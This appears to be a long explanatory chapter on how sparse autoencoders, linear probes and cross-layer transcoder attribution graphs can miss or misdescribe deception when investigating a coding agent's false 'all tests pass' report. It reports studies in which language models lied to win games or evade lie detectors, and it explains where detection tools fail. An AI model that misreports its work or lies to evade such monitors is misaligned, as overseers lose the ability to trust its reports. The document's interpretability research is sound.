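The network's later layers receive all of x, including e, but only the features have labels. In the toy activation from the coding-agent example, e was (0.1, 0, −0.2). A later unit that reads the direction (0.64, −0.48, 0.36), which is at right angles to both "software tests" and "deception", gets no input from either feature, so its whole input, −0.008, comes from e. That input is tiny, but a list of active features couldn't account for it even if it were large. If the engineer finds no feature for "the tests did not run", the information may be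 missing from the activation or it may be in e.

Researchers call what a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained "dark matter". Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that their three sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet each explained at least 65% of the variance, which could leave up to 35% unexplained. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that "dark matter" covers several quantities with different denominators. Some authors mean the share of variance left unexplained, while others mean the share of influence that passes through error nodes (the unexplained items in a diagram of the computation), so their percentages can't be compared.

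### Why a larger dictionary may not be enough

The obvious way to reduce a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) error is to use a larger dictionary. To examine how much this could help, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict the error, e, from the activation, x. They fitted the matrix B that makes Bx as close as possible to e, which splits the error into a linear part, Bx, and a nonlinear part, e − Bx. Across SAEs for two Gemma 2 models, the linear part accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, and typically for about half.

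If the dictionary lacks a direction d that the network uses, the resulting error would be linear, because it contains d at roughly the strength d·x, a linear function of the activation x. A larger dictionary can add that direction and remove the error. The nonlinear part of the error has no such simple source, and Engels and colleagues suspect that much of it does not consist of unlearned features.

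This fits their measurements in the middle layers of both models. With the number of active features per token held fixed, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so if a small dictionary reconstructs the activation poorly where the agent wrote "pass", a larger one probably will too.

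The evidence that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind is weaker. New SAEs trained on each part of one dictionary's error had an FVU of about 0.59 for the nonlinear part and 0.54 for the linear part, and the features from the nonlinear part were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are small. The prediction that some error would remain at any dictionary size is an extrapolation, although a better method of choosing the active features also left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

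Training an SAE on narrower data may help more than making it larger. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained for a single domain explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope, Google's general-purpose collection of SAEs. The engineer could train an SAE on the coding agent's transcripts.

### Whether the leftover affects the output

In GPT-2, SAE errors seem to fall in directions to which the model is unusually sensitive, so later layers respond to what the SAE leaves unexplained. Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 by replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. They changed much more than when he moved the activations the same distance in a random direction.

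Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced this gap but argued that the comparison was unfair. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly points where they vary little. They instead moved the activation along the difference between two other real activations, which is a mixture of real features if activations are sums of features. SAE errors generally changed the output by about as much as these moves did, though the match varied between layers for reasons they could not explain.

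After this correction, SAE errors no longer appear unusually harmful, but they still aren't harmless noise. If an error changes the output about as much as a mixture of real features of the same size, an investigator has little reason to assume it is irrelevant to an incident. Engels and colleagues likewise found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error both worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

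### A third of the content missing from 99.96% explained

FVU gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector take enormous values on a few tokens, often including the first token of a text. These massive activations attract attention to those tokens and often depend little on what the text is about. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). They call the variance in all other directions content variance.

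Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance. The error along PC1 is at right angles to the rest of the error, so the squared errors add up, and the total FVU is a weighted average:

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. Dropping it and rearranging gives

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁).

For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ was 99.888%, so of every 100,000 units of variance, 99,888 lay along PC1 and the other 112 were content. The SAEs left 37 units unexplained, which means they explained 99.96% of the variance. But almost all of those 37 units were content, so the SAEs failed to explain about 33% of the content. The formula predicts that the reported figure understates the content error by a factor of 893, and the measured factor was 891.5.

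| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance unexplained | Content variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.58% | 4.67% | 20.8% |

The Qwen dictionaries are the worst of the four by content, although they look the best by the usual measure, which ranks the Gemma dictionaries last.

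This affects some public dictionaries much more than others. Delisle and Tan found that the content figure was typically about twice the total for Gemma Scope 2 and 99 times the total for Qwen Scope, but within 5% of it for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The Qwen Scope developers had removed extreme activations before training. When Delisle and Tan removed about 0.8% of activations in the early and middle layers they tested, the ratio of the content figure to the total fell to about 1.03. An investigator can compute the content figure for any dictionary without retraining it.

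Even when measured correctly, an SAE dictionary still misses a lot. Subtracting PC1 from the activations before training the SAEs, then adding it back afterwards, cut Qwen's unexplained content from 33.0% to 21.8%, but removed less than 5% of the content error in the other models.

### Other seeds, other features

An SAE's weights start as random numbers generated from a value called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and matched the features of each pair of SAEs as closely as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. Only 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had about 131,000 features, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia-160M, where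 each had about 32,000. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of these unshared features had good labels. One dictionary contained a feature for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1, but its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. A convincing label therefore doesn't show that a second training run would find the same feature, and neither does low reconstruction error. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when computing power limits training, reconstruction can appear to have converged while dictionaries from different seeds are hardly more alike than random ones.

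Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found features to be more reproducible than the earlier figures suggest. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, with about 16,000 features each, and a feature had a match in another run about 75% of the time. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. They compared only decoder directions and used smaller dictionaries, which probably explains part of the difference from the earlier figures. The stable features accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. On a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable although many still had high labelling scores, so checking whether features recur can reveal a problem that labelling scores miss.

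As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise, but each run divided that region differently. Similarly, a surveyor can give positions on a flat map as distances north and east or as distances north-east and south-east, and both are right. One dictionary might divide a region of the coding agent's activations into "deception" and "test reports", and another into "reassuring the user" and "unfinished work". An engineer who has only the first dictionary will write about deception, with no way to know that another seed would have given her different words.

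Massive activations make this problem worse for the features that investigators are most likely to pick. Delisle and Tan removed features one at a time and ranked them by how much the model's predictions suffered. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. This happens because an SAE can rebuild PC1 from several features that point only partly along it. For example, two features could be 0.6v + 0.8u and 0.6v − 0.8u, where v is PC1 and u is any direction at right angles to it. At strength 10 each, they add up to 12v, because the u parts cancel. Removing the first feature leaves 6v − 8u. The −8u was never in the activation, and it can badly damage the model's output. The engineer would conclude that the feature was important, even though an SAE trained with a different seed would use a different u and so lack that feature.

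This finding is compatible with that of Gerasimov and colleagues, because they compared large groups of features and the PC1 features make up only about 1% of a dictionary. The problem did not appear in two Gemma 2 models with less dominant PC1 directions, or in SAEs that penalise the sum of the strengths. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose to between 77.5% and 96% once features that overlap with PC1 were left out of the ranking.

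With only one SAE, the engineer can't tell whether her "deception" feature would recur in SAEs trained with other seeds. She could check by training a few more, if she has the resources. Agreement between public SAEs may not be a substitute, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

### When a partial account is enough

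Defenders of SAEs can reply that every explanation omits something, and that an account of 70% of an activation may be correct about that 70%. Paulo and Belrose themselves recommend viewing a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and a decomposition can be useful without being complete or unique.

For an incident, the reply holds for claims about the effect of a particular change. Suppose the engineer subtracts the "deception" feature's contribution from the activation and leaves the rest unchanged, including the error term e. If the false test report then appears in 5 of 100 reruns instead of 60, that change reduced the false reports, whatever e contains and whether or not an autoencoder trained from another seed would learn the same feature. She still has to show that an equally large change elsewhere doesn't have the same effect, and that the label "deception"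 is right.

A sparse autoencoder's features can't establish that something was absent from a model's activations. The claim "no feature indicated that the agent knew the tests had not run" covers only the part of the activation that the autoencoder reconstructs. The features also can't establish that one of them was the main cause, because a ranking of features by influence leaves out the reconstruction error, which might have more influence than any feature.

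The engineer can test whether the unexplained part mattered by rerunning the agent with x̂ in place of x, so that the later layers receive only what the dictionary rebuilds. If the false report still appears in about 60 of 100 reruns, the features were probably sufficient to produce it. A fall to 10 would suggest that the report depended on something in e, or just that the substitution disrupted the agent. To tell which, she can use Lee and Heimersheim's comparison and move the activation the same distance along the difference between two unrelated activations. If the false report persists after that change but not after e is removed, the dictionary probably has no features for part of its cause.

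## When the tools find nothing in the incident transcript

Suppose the engineer had searched the coding agent's transcript and found no active feature with a label about deception. Her report might then read, "We found no sign that the model was deceiving the user." That is reassuring only if the search would have found deception had there been any, which depends on four premises:

- The model represents this kind of deception in a way that one feature can capture.
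- The dictionary of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) contains that feature.
- The feature becomes active on text like this transcript.
- The engineer would recognise the feature when she saw it.

If each of the four premises had, for example, an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 41%.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests the whole inference on verifiable lies. The researchers gave 38 language models the record of a party game in which the model secretly leads one faction and the other players demand to know its side. Lying is the easiest way to win, and every model lied at least once. The researchers then examined such lies with Gemma Scope. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only a feature for secrecy was reliably active.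 The findings are preliminary, with as few as two games for some models. They show that a null result can accompany a plain lie, but they don't show which premise of the inference failed.

### Four places where the inference can fail

A model may be able to lie without using a general concept of deception. The coding agent's activations might represent that the tests did not run, that the user wants good news and that a summary comes next, and these representations could be enough to produce the false report. In that case, there would be no deception feature to find, even with a better dictionary.

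The dictionary can also lack a concept that the model has. When Adly Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to list the boroughs of London, it named them all. But *Resurrecting the Salmon* recounts that their dictionary of 34 million features covered only about 60% of the boroughs. An SAE has a fixed number of features, and training favors using them for frequent patterns. False reports about software tests are rare in web text, so an SAE may have no feature for them.

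Even a feature that is in the dictionary can fail to activate when it should. A feature's sensitivity is the share of texts fitting its concept that activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports average sensitivities of 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 features, but 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a deception feature, but its features fail to activate on more of the texts that fit their concepts. According to *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), these failures are concentrated in rare features, while common ones almost always activate when they should. A deception feature is probably rare. Another cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some texts. For example, a feature for "test summaries" might be active during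 a false summary while the deception feature is not.

Finally, the relevant feature may be active but have a label that nobody thought to search for. In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave Llama models 149 prompts that invited insider trading and looked for features that separated the cases where the model traded from those where it refused. The best included features labeled "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns". They take this as a sign that features carry information about compliance even when their labels don't mention it, but the features may just reflect that transcripts with trades contain more about trading. Either way, a search for "deception" would have missed them.

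Searching for features by example instead of by label can still miss useful ones. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a model can answer a question from the text in front of it, which is similar to whether the coding agent had any test results to report. They searched a Gemma 2 dictionary of 131,000 features using 2,000 reading-comprehension questions, half of them unanswerable. The best features were right about 80% of the time on new questions of the same type, compared with 90% for a linear probe on the full activation. Some of these features also worked on other types of question, but they did badly on yes/no questions. The dictionary contained good features for yes/no questions, but the search had not picked them out. The linear probe failed on questions about celebrities.

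### Text unlike the training text

The transcript of a coding agent can contain many thousands of tokens of source code, error logs and tool output, whereas general-purpose SAEs are mostly trained on web text. Even the Gemma Scope SAEs for Google's chat model were trained on ordinary documents formatted as user prompts, which included none of the model's own replies. The transcript may also come from a later version of the model than the one whose activations the SAE was trained on.

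*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) shows how much an SAE's training data can matter. The researchers trained two SAEs on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens each. One learned from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other from a million chatbot conversations. The researchers then tested how well each SAE captured the "refusal direction", a direction in the activations of chat models that, when removed, makes them comply with many harmful requests. On chat data, the web-text SAE explained nearly as much of the variance as the chat SAE (75% versus 81%), but a single feature from the chat SAE approximated the refusal direction better than 32 features from the web-text SAE combined. An investigator who checked only the explained variance would not have noticed that the concept was missing from the web-text SAE.

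The gap was smaller in a larger model. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Gemma Scope SAEs rebuilt the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, which rose to 0.98 after further training on chats.

A change in the model seems to harm an SAE's performance less than a change in the kind of text. In the Qwen experiment, an SAE trained on the base model (the version before chat training) with chat data captured refusal better than one trained on the chat model with web text. *SAEs usually transfer*, also from 2024, found that SAEs for the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Mistral-7B worked well on the chat versions, except on activations with extreme values, which were fewer than 1% of the total. The same approach failed on the first Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights an unusual amount.

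Some SAEs have been useful far from their training data. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the GPT-4o base model's activations on ordinary documents, then applied it to chats with later versions of the model and found features that affected misaligned behaviour. A mismatch in training data still makes it harder to interpret a search that finds nothing. None of these experiments used long agent transcripts, so they don't show how much an SAE would miss in them.

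### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a task where they knew the right answers. The task was to detect from Gemma 2 9B's activations whether a user's prompt had harmful intent. They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns than one that can use the whole activation.

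The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. The researchers added jailbreaks (texts designed to make a model comply) to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two jailbreaks and two ways of making prompts innocuous that did not occur in training.

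The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. A linear probe on the full activation scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training set. Probes that combined about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

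In another comparison, they trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. The probe scored 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. An engineer who validated this SAE on familiar prompts would conclude that it lost almost nothing relevant, and would miss the larger loss on unfamiliar prompts, which are the most like the inputs in an incident.

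Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, the SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or not at all, or its features may represent accidental patterns as well as they represent real ones. The comparison also favoured the linear probe in one respect, because the team had used SAE features to clean the data. One of the best features for separating the two original collections responded to question marks, since only the harmless collection contained questions. Without the cleaning, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks too.

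Other comparisons mostly agree. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that SAE probes beat simpler methods only rarely, for example when many training labels were wrong. For deception, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found a smaller disadvantage. At the one layer it tested in Gemma-2-27B, classifiers on SAE features performed about the same as classifiers on the full activations, or slightly worse.

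Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority after these results, but still recommends SAEs for exploring puzzling failures. SAEs need no labelled examples, whereas a linear probe can only find what someone has trained it to find. This makes SAEs useful for suggesting possible causes of an incident, because an investigator can follow up any relevant feature that is active. They don't help to rule out the model as the cause, since finding no such feature leaves the investigator with nothing to follow up.

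### A dictionary for the agent's own domain

The nearest precedent for training an SAE on the agent's own transcripts is *Resurrecting the Salmon*, which trained SAEs on 195,000 medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope. They also had features for medical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis, where a Gemma Scope dictionary had one for the word "often". Their remaining error was smaller and harder to predict from the activation, which suggests that they missed fewer medical concepts.

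This solves part of the problem of missing features, but the experiments include no detection task, so the gain in explained variance is not evidence of better detection. They also include no text from outside medicine, so they don't show how these SAEs handle inputs from other domains. An SAE trained on ordinary agent transcripts would probably have good features for file edits and test logs, but if false reports are rare in those transcripts, it may still have none for deception.

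Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that adding synthetic text about bioweapons to an SAE's training data produced more features on that subject. The engineer could similarly add staged lies to her SAE's training data. But she could also use those lies to train a linear probe, which will often detect lying better.

### How far a null result should lower belief

Staged lies also let the engineer test all four premises at once. She could have the same version of the agent produce 100 transcripts in which it knowingly reports tests that never ran, and 100 honest transcripts of similar length with the same tools. A colleague who doesn't know which are which then searches them exactly as she searched the incident transcript. The share of lies that the colleague flags is the detection rate h, and the share of honest transcripts flagged is the false-alarm rate f. If the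 probability of deception was p before the search, then after a null result it is

p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search detects 30% of lies, raises false alarms on 5% of honest transcripts, and starts from a probability of 50%. A null result then gives

0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.42.

Finding nothing should lower her belief only from 50% to about 42%. A positive result would raise it to 86%, so a tool can be good for supporting an accusation but nearly useless for dismissing one. The next table, also with invented numbers, shows how much the detection rate matters.

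| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability of deception after a null result, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 30% | 5% | 42% |
| 60% | 5% | 30% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% |

A small test leaves the detection rate uncertain. If the colleague finds 6 of 20 staged lies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%, and the probability after a null result could range from 33% to 48%. Searching again with a second SAE adds less than the formula implies if both SAEs tend to miss the same cases.

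The staged lies may also be easier to detect than the real one. The simplest way to stage a lie is to instruct the model to tell it. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found SAE features that were strongly active under one kind of instruction, truthful or deceptive, and nearly inactive under the other. Such features might respond to the instruction rather than to the lie, and the coding agent was not instructed to lie. The engineer should therefore stage several kinds of lie, some without instructions, and leave at least one kind out of any data used to train the detector to see whether it still finds that kind.

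### Null results that carry weight

A null result from a validated detector can be strong evidence, even when the detector uses SAE features. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) selected 1,598 features whose labels contained words such as "lie" or "deceit" and trained a classifier on them. On held-out data of the same kind, the classifier caught most lies with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It needed a false-alarm rate above 10% to catch more than 99% of them.

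The strict setting is best for accusing a model of lying but wrong for clearing it, because it misses more lies. If the classifier catches 99% of lies with a 10% false-alarm rate, a null result lowers the probability of a lie from 50% to about 1%. If it catches 60% at the strict setting (an invented figure, since "most" could mean more), a null result lowers that probability only to about 29%. An investigator who wants to rule out a lie should accept more false alarms and check each one by other means.

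These figures apply only to inputs like those in the validation data. Google DeepMind's linear probe for harmful intent has passed a harder test, in which it worked on jailbreaks and prompt collections that it had not been trained on. A low score on another prompt of that general kind would be good evidence that the prompt was harmless. A probe for the coding agent would need its own test. Suppose it caught 95 of 100 staged false reports in the agent's transcripts, including kinds left out of its training, and raised false alarms on 5 of 100 honest ones. If it then did not flag the incident transcript, the engineer would have good reason to set aside the deception explanation and test whether the agent had completed a template.

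## Replacement models that compute differently from the real network

Sparse autoencoders and probes examine activations one layer at a time, so they mostly provide evidence that information was present. To show that the coding agent used it, the engineer has to trace a path from the transcript to the words "all tests pass". The most developed method traces such paths through a simplified substitute for the network, and the substitute can produce the same words by a different path.

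### How researchers make an attribution graph

The MLPs are the main obstacle to tracing, because each one mixes its inputs in a complicated way. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for an MLP that takes the MLP's input and approximates its output, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation from itself (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads the activation at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained CLTs for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. An open-source tool, *circuit-tracer*, makes attribution graphs like theirs for other models.

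The CLT's version of the MLP output at layer 3, for example, is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃,

where aⱼ lists the strengths of the features that read layer j, and Dⱼ₃ holds the patterns those features write to layer 3. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the true output y, summed over all layers, along with a penalty for using many features. Nothing in this objective requires the CLT to compute y in the same steps as the network. The largest CLTs also had reconstruction errors of about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku.

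The replacement model uses the CLT in place of all the MLPs. In this model, an error at one layer changes the input to the next, so errors can build up.

To prevent this, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local" replacement model for the one prompt they want to explain. They run the original network on that prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the factors by which it rescales activations. They freeze both at these values and add back whatever the CLT missed at each layer. One feature's effect on another is then linear, so the edge between them in the graph equals the first feature's strength multiplied by a fixed weight. The missing parts become error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own. The graph therefore can't show why the attention patterns took the values they did, or where the contents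 of an error node came from.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand, because none of the automatic methods Ameisen and colleagues tried grouped them well enough. The simplified diagrams in their paper also leave out necessary features that they considered boring, such as one for "this is a math problem". A diagram in an incident report therefore reflects someone's judgment about which parts of the computation are interesting.

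### Why the output always matches

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the network, but this is not strong evidence for the graph because the match is guaranteed. The correction at each layer is e = y − ŷ, so ŷ + e = y for any ŷ. Even if a transcoder always produced zero, e would equal y, and the local replacement model would still give "all tests pass" its original probability. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to an approximation of a curve at one point, which agrees with the curve there but diverges further away.

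Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on corrections, which appear in the graph as error nodes. Both use the absolute value of every edge, scaled so that each node's inputs add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. The replacement score is the total strength of all paths from the input tokens to the output, and the rest of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.

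Suppose the engineer's graph is a single chain. The heading "Summary of changes" activates a "summary" feature, which activates a "report success" feature, which promotes the word "pass". An error node also feeds into each step.

| Node | Input from the chain | Input from errors | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output "pass" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| "Report success" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| "Summary" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

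The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The completeness score is

(1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.9 + 0.72) = 0.76.

The graph accounts for about three-quarters of the input its nodes receive, but only about a third of the influence on "pass" traces back to the prompt. Longer chains widen this gap. If every step loses 20% to errors, completeness stays at 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four.

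For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", the CLT graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph from per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Shorter paths probably explain part of the CLT's higher replacement score. On another prompt, CLT paths averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. The shorter paths are an improvement only if the real network doesn't perform the steps they leave out.

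### How often the substitute gives the same answer

Without the error corrections, the replacement model is no longer guaranteed to match the original. The best CLT for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, reported much higher agreement for per-layer transcoders on Qwen-3 models, at 98.7% for the smallest (0.6 billion weights) and at least 97.3% for three larger ones. They used 50 prompts for each of three memory operations, and every prompt ended in a fixed piece of formatting. In one operation, the model only had to choose among four commands, such as "UPDATE" and "DELETE". The engineer can't infer from these figures what agreement to expect on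 a long transcript full of code and error logs, where it might be closer to 50%.

In the smallest model, Mao and colleagues detected no effect of the leading features on how the model extracted or recalled facts. They argued that the 98.7% agreement ruled out poor transcoders as the reason. The agreement does make a grossly inaccurate transcoder unlikely, but a replacement model can predict the right token while representing the intermediate steps badly.

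### Reconstruction and replacement

A transcoder can closely match the numbers an MLP produces (reconstruction) but fail to preserve the model's predictions (replacement). Missing 1% of the MLP's output in a direction that later layers depend on can change the predictions more than missing 30% in directions they ignore. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, but note that their training reduces reconstruction error only as a proxy for improving the replacement score. Training directly on the replacement score proved unstable.

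In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested an alternative to transcoders that kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, about 50 per token, and applied a trained linear correction to the result. This reconstructed the MLP outputs much worse than transcoders did but changed the model's predictions less. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct is irrelevant to behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear correction's training also targeted the model's predictions, which standard transcoder training doesn't do.

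They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. These "neuron features" accounted for more than half of feature activity in the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models. Neuron features responded to small changes in input much as the real MLP did, while other features matched it poorly. In a dictionary of about a million features, about 10,500 of the 11,500 neuron features recurred in a second training run, compared with about 1% of the rest. If the engineer's graph depends on a feature that isn't a neuron feature, she has less reason to think the feature corresponds to anything in the network.

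Using neurons instead has drawbacks too. At the usual number of active features, neuron graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders. Neurons also tend to respond to several concepts at lower activity levels. Transcoders had a dedicated response to about three-quarters of the two-word phrases tested, while neurons almost never had one.

### Steps that cross-layer transcoders skip

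CLT training can reward leaving out intermediate steps, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a blog post that became a paper at the ICML machine learning conference. The researchers demonstrated this on a network whose computation they had written by hand. It computes whether a and b differ and c and d also differ, where each input is either 1 or −1. With ReLU(x) meaning x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, the first layer computes

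e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1),
g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

and the second computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). For a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, the first layer gives e = 1 and h = 1, and the second gives i = 1. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and i = 0.

They trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features ever activated. Instead, four first-layer features each activated for one of the four input combinations whose answer is yes, and wrote the final answer directly. A feature can do this by computing ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3), which equals 1 for the combination above and 0 for the other 15 inputs. The resulting graph runs straight from input to answer. In the real network, the answer depends on e, f, g and h, and cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer. Because the CLT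 makes no errors, its graph needs no error nodes, so both scores would be perfect even though the graph misdescribes the mechanism.

One reader of the post asked for an input on which the substitute and the network give different answers. For lookup features like the one above, one such input is a = 2, b = −1, c = 1, d = 1, where the network computes e = 2 and i = 1 but all four lookup features stay at 0. Tests on the original 16 inputs could not have revealed this difference, which matters because incidents often involve inputs unlike those in the training data.

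The sparsity penalty rewards skipping because it grows with the combined length of all the patterns a feature writes. If one feature writes a pattern of length 1 to each of nine layers, the combined length is √9 = 3. If nine separate features each write a pattern of length 1 to one layer, their lengths add up to 9. The CLT therefore gets a lower penalty if one early feature replaces several later ones.

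This has a limit, because if the network had to check ten pairs instead of two, a lookup table would have to recognise 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The researchers also say that their toy network may not represent real language models. Another reader changed the penalty on CLTs for Qwen 3 to remove the discount and saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers, which suggests the discount is at most part of the reason.

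The evidence from real models is indirect. In GPT-2, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence in CLT graphs came from the first two layers. The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence. When the model predicted "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the per-layer graph included a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering against it changed the prediction to "selling". The same feature worked on an invented licence, which the model can't have memorised. The CLT graph had no equivalent feature and made the prediction look like pure memorisation. The steering result favours the per-layer explanation, although the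 researchers accept that the CLT could still be right in this case.

Ameisen and colleagues had noted a related problem. On a prompt about capital cities, per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but this interaction wasn't visible in the cross-layer transcoder graph. They accepted the risk of unfaithfulness to get graphs that people can read.

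This bias matters for the coding agent because the two rival explanations differ in their intermediate steps. If the agent represented that the tests had not run and then chose to conceal it, the path from the heading to "pass" includes those two steps. A CLT that skips them would show the heading leading directly to "pass", which looks like the completion of a template. A short path in a CLT graph is therefore weak evidence against deception.

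### One edited fact

Developers often update a model after someone has trained a transcoder for it. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, measured the effect of a very small update. They changed the weights of Gemma-2-2B so that it gave a false answer to one factual question, for example placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and then made graphs of the edited model with the original CLT. Over 20 edits, the replacement score on prompts about the changed fact fell by a median of about 0.3, while the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither score moved appreciably on prompts about related, unchanged facts.

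For the Eiffel Tower, the replacement score was 0.49 after the edit. The graph still matched the edited model's output because the error nodes supplied what the CLT could no longer model. Training the CLT further on general text from the edited model did not restore the score.

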